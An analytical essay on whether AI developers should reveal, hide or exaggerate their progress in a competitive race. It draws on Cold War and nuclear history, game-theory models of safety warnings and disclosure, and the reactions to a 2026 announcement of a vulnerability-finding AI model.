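**The missile gap.** In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviets were exaggerating in the hope that the Americans would conclude they were hopelessly behind, stay out of a race for long-range missiles and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by rushing to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

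This is the clearest warning against exaggeration. The Soviets' boast, which nobody could check, frightened the United States without convincing it that racing was hopeless. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviets might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what they had. Their own figures cast doubt on this, because the United States built nearly all of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after learning that it was ahead. The false alarm therefore can't have kept the buildup going, though it may have started it.

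Overestimating a rival can also start a race, even when the rival has said nothing about its progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

In the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Each country had known the other had a satellite program, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, he pushed the delayed American program to move faster. An American test failed in December, but the United States put a satellite into orbit in January 1958, only four months after the Soviets. By the mid-1960s, it was spending more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA.

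Sputnik supports understatement better than the missile gap does, because a true and public demonstration spurred on a rival that was close behind. A company that shows off a new AI model may do the same to its competitors. But a space race was much less dangerous than a race to build superhuman AI would be, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The two cases are also hardly independent tests of the model, since they involve the same countries in the same month, and the American officials rushing to build missiles had both seen the satellite and heard the boast.

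South Africa began working on nuclear weapons in secret in 1971. It assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, then dismantled the program. The United States was suspicious because South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and it stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. But no rival started a weapons program in response, and other governments reacted only moderately because they didn't know how far South Africa had got.

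Of the four cases, South Africa's best supports understatement, since the state made a dangerous advance, said nothing and set off no race, but the support is still not very strong. Emery-Xu and colleagues count South Africa as close to a capable leader, which is odd for a country with six bombs in a world with two nuclear superpowers. It's also hard to know which rival would have started a program if South Africa had announced its own. And while its silence kept rivals calm, it also kept other governments from pressing South Africa harder to stop. An AI company that hides a dangerous advance would also hide it from people who might want to stop it.

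The sizes of most nuclear arsenals are public, so countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are. Even countries with the technical ability to build them, such as Argentina and Brazil, have mostly preferred to develop peaceful nuclear technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its unusually high enmity.

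If openness about a large lead discourages competitors, the leader has no reason to understate it. But countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also get help with nuclear technology, and those that try to build a bomb risk retaliation. Both probably do more to keep countries from building one than published warhead counts do. The nuclear case is also a poor match for AI at present, because the leading American and Chinese developers are much closer in capability than the United States and Brazil ever were in nuclear weapons.

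Researchers chose these four cases to illustrate a model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. They suggest that exaggeration is the worst policy, since it frightened the rival and gained the Soviets nothing. The evidence on silence is less clear. It worked for South Africa, but Soviet silence might still have left the Americans overestimating Soviet missiles.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at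 least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found essentially no difference, with an effect size of −0.027 (Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations). Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two, with effect sizes of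 0.34 and 0.32.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe, depending on what else the analysis took into account. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The result about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in an analysis that ignored first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponents chose Safe, those who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything.

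The experiment also can't show whether secrecy helps, because every player could see the opponent's progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last move. Hiding the opponent's progress from half the pairs would test the models much more directly. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, so players didn't have to worry that a rival's recklessness would cause a shared disaster.

If the copying is real, what rivals learn about each other's safety practices matters as well as what they learn about each other's abilities. A company that keeps quiet about everything also hides its precautions, so its competitors may assume it is cutting corners and do the same.

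### What the models leave out

Both race models fix each competitor's capability before the race begins and measure only how recklessly competitors then behave. They leave out the ways a claim about AI capabilities could speed up development, such as bringing in investors, starting a government program or giving a rival a useful idea. A claim could therefore make competitors less reckless and still bring dangerous AI years sooner.

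The models also assume that competitors either know the truth about each other or know nothing, so nobody can boast, hedge or lie. Real companies and governments hear claims that they can rarely verify, from people with reasons to distort them. Khrushchev's claim about missiles gave the Americans a confident false belief, a case these models leave out. A developer that understates its progress also creates a false belief if rivals believe it, and if they don't, they may overestimate its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to the actual choice by letting a laboratory decide whether to issue a warning that may signal its progress.

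Rivals can try released products themselves, so understatement matters most for models a company uses only internally and for research still under way.

Some of the simplifications make the race look safer than it is. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a losing developer can also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which both competitors' precautions count. If they count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level up to 45 percent lower than in the basic model, because it gets less of the benefit from its own caution. Other models cover different causes of risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the danger depending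 on the size of the market.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

The most important omission is probably the possibility that competitors could agree to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. To enforce one, companies would have to know what their rivals were doing.

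In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they develop a technology. Each can stop for good at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk passes a certain level. But if each finds out only after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster strikes, because a company that stopped first would fall behind while its unaware rival kept adding to the danger.

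In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when companies would keep to a slower pace without government help. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a company can develop AI at full speed, and a company can hide its progress for six months before releasing a model. By cheating on the agreed pace, it could gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone noticed. If racing is only slightly dangerous, the companies won't hold back however much they know about each other's progress. If racing is extremely dangerous, they can hold back even when progress stays hidden for a long time. If the danger is in between, they can hold back only if progress comes to light soon enough, so companies might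 benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models.

Whether companies in a close race should hide their progress depends on whether they could all slow down. Hiding a narrow lead may stop a rival from cutting corners if nobody can slow down. But if a mutual slowdown is possible, hiding progress makes it harder to achieve, because rivals can't tell a company that is modestly understating its progress from one that is cheating.

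More openness doesn't always make a race safer, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company may suspect that its rival will never stop. If they trust each other very little, they race to disaster however much they can see of each other. At an intermediate level of trust, somewhat faster news about the rival can make things worse, because each company then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when the news is fast enough.

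## How a safety warning tells competitors about progress

A company that keeps its research secret can still reveal its progress by reporting a danger, because it can usually find a dangerous ability only in a model it has already built. In the best-known case, Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software.

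### The Mythos announcement

The flaws included some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

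Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It started Project Glasswing, which gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. These partners and organizations were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. By October it was offering its most capable models to security professionals more widely, in three tiers of access.

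To limit what attackers could learn, Anthropic published technical details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had the details without revealing them.

Anthropic was much less careful about what rivals could learn. In the same announcement, it published test scores showing a large jump over its next-best model and described Mythos Preview's scores on several coding tasks as the highest of any model yet. It also listed prices and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the dangerous skills came from general improvements, not special training in hacking. A competitor could reasonably conclude that its own models would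 develop the same skills if it kept improving them.

Two weeks later, Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview. A Chinese technology blog translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* complained more precisely that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model, "but it's telling you exactly how strong that model is". Another Chinese outlet imagined Anthropic charging companies protection money.

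Altman runs a competitor, and a week before the interview his company had released a security model only to vetted users. The flaws were real, and developers patched the three described above. So the phrase is unfair to the warning, but fits the scores and prices that came with it. Software maintainers needed to know about the flaws and how soon attackers might find them. They had less use for coding scores, although the scores may have helped persuade some of them to take the warning seriously.

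### How OpenAI responded

On April 14, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze software without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) interpreted this as OpenAI's response to Mythos.

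According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the program began in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and the new version was meant to prepare for more capable models due within months. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's schedule. Even if it did, OpenAI mostly loosened restrictions on an existing model and let more defenders use it, which is different from speeding up its research.

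There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of other people's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI published a solution on September 8. But the rumors were about mathematics, and a burst of work on one problem is a much smaller commitment than training a new model sooner than planned.

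### How the American government responded

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the risk of cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met with the country's major lenders three days later. Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out".

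This was a fast and useful response, but the public announcement may not have caused it. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with American officials, so Bessent and Powell probably acted on what they had heard in private.

The White House took longer. In late May it had an executive order ready and had invited AI executives to the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

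He signed a weaker version on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government examination for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, down from 90 in the May draft. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching software flaws, and it ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

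The order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*, Mythos seemed to have fueled the administration's change of approach. A software security executive told CPO Magazine that Mythos had accelerated the change, but noted that Google, Microsoft and xAI already had voluntary testing agreements with the government. The warning probably sped up a policy that was already under way, and fear of China then seems to have weakened it.

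In mid-June the government barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It relaxed the controls about two weeks later, after working with the company on security, Fortune (2026) reported.

### How China responded

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk described the mood in April as slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting the claims. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Project Glasswing shut out Chinese companies, which would have to find and patch the flaws on their own. They thought the gap in security technology might widen further and would be hard to close in the short term, which amounts to a defensive argument for catching up.

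In June a co-founder of Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, told Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) described this as the latest in a long series of tit-for-tat restrictions. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing had watched Washington take control of who could use tools like Mythos and wanted the same power. By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos as an offensive weapon and resented being unable to get it even for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg reporting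 relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

Some of the response was more cautious. In May, reports of possible official AI talks between the U.S. and China put the subject back on the two governments' public agenda for the first time in two years, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for early warning of AI risks and for AI to stay under human control.

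It's hard to say how much of this came from the warning. Within about ten weeks, China learned that the model existed, that American companies could use it and Chinese ones couldn't, and that the US government was willing to cut off foreigners altogether. The resentment was mostly about access. Z.ai was already trying to build the best models it could, and its co-founder's promise may have been a boast he would have made about whichever American model was ahead. Anthropic might have avoided some of the alarm by saying less, but it could hardly have given the model to dozens of organizations without the news getting out.

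### Ding's model

Haotian Ding, of the School of Finance at Renmin University in Beijing, built a mathematical model of the problem in November 2026. It deliberately leaves out test scores and other direct news about performance. A rival can learn about progress only by working out what kind of laboratory would issue a warning. The model has four steps:

1. Laboratory A tests its AI and may find evidence of a danger that outsiders can verify. It also knows how much a warning would cost to prepare, and whether its research is advanced, which here means that it has passed a milestone but a rival could still catch up.
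2. If A has evidence, it either warns the public or stays silent. If it has none, it has to stay silent, so there are no false alarms.
3. If A warns, defenders fix the problem, which makes an accident less likely.
4. Laboratory B, the rival, sees whether A has warned, and then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Speeding up, which Ding calls pursuit, makes an accident more likely.

A warning from A confirms the danger, which gives B a reason to slow down, since an accident would hurt both laboratories. But it also suggests that A is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable and gives B a reason to hurry.

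In Ding's worked example, 20 percent of projects turn up evidence of danger. Of those projects, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the others. B gains 10 by speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up costs B 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. After a warning, then:

B's expected gain from speeding up = 10 × (chance that A is advanced) − 6

So B speeds up only if it puts that chance at 60 percent or more. Without any news, B keeps to its plan because it would expect to lose 1.4 by speeding up. If the law made every laboratory publish its evidence, B would put the chance at 70 percent after each warning and would always speed up.

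### Why the most advanced laboratories keep quiet

When laboratories can choose, the advanced ones warn less often because they have a valuable lead to lose. In the example, pursuit costs A 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't. The cost of preparing a warning, which includes checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The return to reporting is what A gains from a warning before these costs, including a lower risk of accident and any outside reward. A warns if

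preparation cost < return − (loss from pursuit × chance of pursuit)

Suppose the return is 4, the preparation cost is 3, and B speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. A less advanced laboratory accepts a preparation cost of up to 3.4, so it warns. With the same evidence, an advanced laboratory accepts a cost of only up to 2.2, so it does not warn.

B understands this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory one. In the example, it lowers its estimate of the probability that A is advanced from 70 to 60 percent. It still fully believes that the danger is real, because the evidence is verifiable.

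The figure of 61 percent comes from a balance between the two laboratories. If B never sped up, advanced laboratories would warn as readily as others, so a warning would mean a 70 percent chance that A was advanced, and B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would withhold warnings that the chance would drop to 44 percent, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The chance is exactly 60 percent, which leaves B indifferent, only when B speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Real companies don't choose at random like this, but Ding gets a similar pattern from rivals with different costs, where some would speed up after a warning and others wouldn't.

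### The worked example

The table compares three situations. In the first two, a laboratory can only warn publicly. In the third, it can also report to defenders through a channel the rival can't see.

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with evidence that report it | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories with evidence that report it | 28% | 50% | 33% |
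| Chance that a laboratory that warns publicly is advanced | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

Ding's model produces these values from invented inputs, so they don't measure anything that AI companies have done. The direction of the changes matters more than their size.

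Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but the chance rises by 4 points if B speeds up in response. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average as long as B speeds up less than 75 percent of the time, which is the case at a return of 4. At a return of 7, advanced laboratories have enough reason to warn even though B is certain to speed up, so B speeds up after every warning and each one makes an accident more likely.

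The rival's belief about progress barely changes between the first two columns. Someone who checked only the accuracy of published warnings and the sort of laboratories that issued them would see more warnings of the same quality. They might think the higher return had worked, but they would miss that every warning now provoked a rival.

The changes in risk look tiny partly because most laboratories with evidence stay silent. In the example, the chance of an accident is 3.6 percent without any warnings, and it would fall by 0.6 percentage points if every laboratory with evidence warned and B never sped up. Fear of pursuit is only part of why laboratories stay silent. At a return of 4, about a fifth of laboratories with evidence warn, and only a third would if they had no rival to worry about. For the other two-thirds, a warning takes too much work to prepare. Making warnings easier to prepare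 might therefore help more than reassuring laboratories about their rivals, although it could also lead to more pursuit.

### Adding a confidential channel

The confidential channel in the third column protects defenders less than a public warning does, because it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. A laboratory's return from using the channel is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory that can report confidentially has little reason to accept a high risk of pursuit. It gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, while a 61 percent chance of pursuit would mean an expected loss of about 1.8. If B kept pursuing that often, even less advanced laboratories would report confidentially. If B pursued after only 15 percent of public warnings, a less advanced laboratory would expect to lose 0.15 and would warn publicly, but an advanced one would expect to lose 0.45 and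 would still report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, so B would have no reason to react to them. Equilibrium returns when B pursues after just 8 percent of public warnings, because an advanced laboratory then expects to lose 0.25 from pursuit, the same amount it would give up by reporting confidentially. At that point, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, and the rest warn publicly.

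The channel also helps laboratories that don't use it. It makes a public warning a less reliable sign that the sender is far ahead, unless rivals speed up less often. Most of the extra safety comes from this effect rather than from what defenders learn in private. Under Ding's formulas, a channel that gave defenders almost no protection would still increase the reduction in risk from 0.024 to about 0.09 points, provided laboratories received the same outside reward for using it.

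This result depends on the confidential channel never leaking. In practice, defenders who receive a confidential report have to patch software that competitors also use, and engineers talk and change jobs. A rival that hears a rumor of a confidential report may take it as a stronger sign of progress than a public warning, because in the model only advanced laboratories use the channel.

### Why unrewarded warnings lower the risk

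Ding proves that if a laboratory gets nothing out of warning except a smaller chance of an accident, its voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely overall, even though some of them provoke a rival. A laboratory in this position warns only if

A's loss from an accident × (protection − extra danger from pursuit × chance of pursuit) ≥ preparation cost + competitive loss from pursuit × chance of pursuit

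The right side is the money and advantage A loses by issuing the warning. That loss is above zero, so the left side must be too, which means the protection for defenders outweighs the danger from pursuit. A fears the same accident as everyone else, so by choosing to warn despite the loss, it shows that it expects the warning to reduce everyone's risk. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference.

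The proof doesn't show that laboratories will warn often enough. In the worked example, the smaller chance of an accident is worth only 0.75 to A. The rest of the return, 3.25 in the first column and 6.25 in the second, is outside reward. Without any reward, fewer than 1 percent of all projects produce a warning, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.020 points. In a second possible outcome, nobody warns because everyone assumes that a warning could come only from an advanced laboratory and would certainly provoke a rival. Ding considers this outcome unstable because less advanced laboratories would gain the most by warning. That may be too optimistic, since the industry is already used to staying silent.

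An outside reward is anything else a laboratory gets for warning, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity. Subtracting it from the right side of the inequality can make that side negative, and a laboratory may then gain by warning even when pursuit does more harm than defenders can undo. In the example, a moderate reward is still better than none, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The best reward is about 1.7, which nearly doubles the fall in risk, to 0.039 points. With a reward above 4.2, warnings make an accident more likely.

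This makes Altman's complaint more precise. If Anthropic expected its announcement to win customers, investors or influence in Washington, it had an outside reward, and we can no longer infer from its decision to warn that the warning made people safer. That doesn't show that the warning did harm, since a modest reward improves matters in the model. But people have to judge the warning by how many flaws defenders fixed and how much rivals sped up.

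### What the result depends on

Ding's conclusions rest on several assumptions, some of which fit the Mythos case badly:

- **The rival can still catch up.** If A's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage B.
- **B has room to speed up and wouldn't do so without news.** A company that already spends all the money and computing power it can get won't go much faster because of a warning.
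- **Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.** Otherwise a warning would reveal nothing about progress, and B would only learn that rushing is risky.
- **Pursuit hurts advanced laboratories more.** Without this, they would warn as often as the others and B would have no reason to discount a warning.
- **A warning is verifiable and contains nothing except the danger.** Nobody can exaggerate, and nobody publishes test scores.
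- **Defenders always act on a warning, and both laboratories are exposed to the same accident.** If a warning protected A's own customers while pursuit endangered other people, A could warn without any reward and still raise the overall risk.

The result about unrewarded warnings holds for any spread of preparation costs. If rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, larger rewards still lead to more warnings and more pursuit, but the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory rises slightly instead of staying fixed.

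Anthropic's announcement most obviously broke the assumption about test scores. OpenAI could read the scores, so it didn't have to infer anything from Anthropic's decision to warn. If the announcement sped up rivals, Anthropic could have avoided part of that effect by issuing the same warning without the scores, but not all of it, because the flaws themselves were evidence of what Mythos Preview could do.

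Ding's model also leaves out governments. In April, a warning from one American company reached Chinese officials as well as software developers, and they could respond with export controls and sanctions as well as faster research. The model doesn't allow a warning to lead to an agreement either, although the Mythos announcement seems to have helped bring the American and Chinese governments back to talking about AI.

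The central prediction, that advanced laboratories keep quiet more often, is hard to check from one announcement by a company that was probably ahead but spoke anyway. Ding proposes comparing public warnings with the confidential records of compulsory safety tests to identify laboratories that did not disclose what they found. A change in the law on whether laboratories must publish their findings could also help test the model. If the model is right, rivals should speed up more often after a finding that a laboratory had to publish than after the same finding published voluntarily.

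## What happens when silence or understatement is noticed

A company that says nothing about its progress leaves its rivals, its customers and the government to guess, and some will guess that it is hiding something. How much they can infer from its silence depends on what they expected to hear.

### How people read silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can fail to hide anything when sellers know how good their product is and can prove it. Buyers assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet, so every seller except the worst has a reason to speak. Economists call this unraveling.

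The order is reversed when AI developers want to look weak, and the weakest disclose first. Suppose their capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove its score for free. If they all keep quiet, outsiders assume an average of 50, so any developer below 50 gains by proving its score. Outsiders then assume that those still silent average 75, which gives developers below 75 a reason to prove their scores too. That raises the assumed average to 87.5, and the process continues until only the strongest developer has nothing to gain by disclosing.

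Unraveling stops early if proving a score is burdensome. If a developer dislikes proving its score as much as it dislikes looking 10 points stronger, unraveling stops at 80. Outsiders then assume the silent developers average 90, so a developer at 80 would look 10 points weaker by proving its score, but the burden of proving it would cancel that benefit.

It also stops if outsiders can't tell whether a developer has anything to report. Suppose half of the developers have no test results yet. Outsiders then take silence to mean a score of about 59, and developers with higher scores can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from those that haven't run the tests. If only a tenth have no results, outsiders take silence to mean about 76. This is also why advanced laboratories in Ding's model can keep quiet about a danger without their silence revealing it.

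Both exceptions apply to AI. A developer can prove that its model has a capability by demonstrating it, but it can hardly prove that it has no better model, or that a test showed the model's full ability. Outsiders also know little about models that a company uses only internally, since a data center running AI systems that do research looks much like one serving customers. And most AI companies want to look strong to investors, who will read silence as weakness even if a nervous rival reads it as strength.

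People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player knew a number and wanted another player to guess high. The informed players often withheld low numbers, and the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when told nothing. Rival laboratories and intelligence agencies presumably scrutinize silence more closely than volunteers in an experiment.

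### Szilard's campaign

The physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, said "Nuts!" and dismissed the idea.

Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious. To Fermi, caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions. At that point Fermi was the one understating the danger, and he saw no need for secrecy because he didn't think there was much to hide.

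A chain reaction requires each splitting atom to release enough neutrons to split others. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to keep results about this private. He promised to send a cable if they agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed this story from private papers and interviews.

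The Columbia group had the same result and had asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's friends won over a laboratory in Washington, leading British physicists and a doubtful Niels Bohr. They proposed sending papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but delaying publication. Joliot's group refused in April because they believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and feared losing funding for their work on nuclear power. They also thought the secret was already out, partly because an American news release had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had found the same thing first.

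On April 22 the French published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons, accidentally exaggerating the true figure of about 2.5. Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and official research began. Before that paper, only one refusal had kept Szilard from an agreement that might have delayed the German program.

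Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and got Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that essentially explained how to make plutonium. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep this finding secret, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree.

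Despite the arrangement, two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward plutonium in June because they hadn't noticed its connection to bombs. The resulting protests helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that screened papers on fission for the journals. Within a few weeks it controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without government help. *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

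### What the secrecy kept from Germany

Weart thought the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) gives a less flattering account of the secrecy. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime measurements and found that the best German graphite really was unsuitable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. Its neutron absorption was about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The Americans had access to unusually clean petroleum coke, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

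Fermi's number might still have helped the Germans see that the problem was impurities rather than the carbon itself. One of them, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months anyway. Even knowing this, they would have had to find cleaner raw material in the middle of a war. The secrecy probably kept a useful clue from Germany, but it's doubtful that Germany would have built a reactor with it.

### Flerov notices

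The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German physics journals didn't mention fission at all. He correctly concluded that scientists in those countries were working on fission in secret, and urged Stalin to act. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes the letter, in which Flerov also complained that officials had ignored his earlier ones.

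Flerov could draw a conclusion from the silence because physicists had recently been publishing so much about fission. In 1939 it was the most exciting subject in physics, and it was hard to believe that everyone had lost interest at once. A steady trickle of dull papers would have revealed less. South Africa's hidden bomb program, by contrast, left no gap in the journals.

It is less clear whether Flerov's letter changed anything. Stalin summoned four leading scientists that November, asked whether a bomb was possible and started a project under Igor Kurchatov. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter may have played some role but that nobody yet knew what had changed Stalin's mind. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* reports that Soviet intelligence had also learned of the British and American efforts and reported them shortly after Germany invaded in June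 1941, well before Flerov looked through the journals. Serious work on the bomb had to wait until the war in Europe ended.

The censorship revealed that the Americans were working on something, but not how to do it. A country fighting for its survival could do little with that hint alone. Rival AI companies have money and computers to spare, so a similar hint may be much more useful to them.

### Withholding the details of GPT-3

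OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 and described how it had trained the model, but withheld the code, the data and the model itself. Several groups then tried to build their own. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, built the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta built OPT-175B. In 2022 a researcher who had studied nine models of this kind estimated how much time these groups had gained or lost because of what developers published.

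| Decision | Effect | Best guess | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing GPT-3's training settings | Saved EleutherAI time | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Withholding the training code | Delayed EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Withholding the training code | Delayed Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Withholding data and the code to process it | Delayed EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

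These are one person's informed guesses, and the ranges are wide. But the difference between EleutherAI and Meta makes sense, because a large company can write its own code. For the same reason, the researcher was 90 percent confident that releasing such code a year or more late would speed up the leading developers by at most a month. Withholding details therefore mainly slows down people with few resources, which helps against misuse but does little to slow a race among the leaders.

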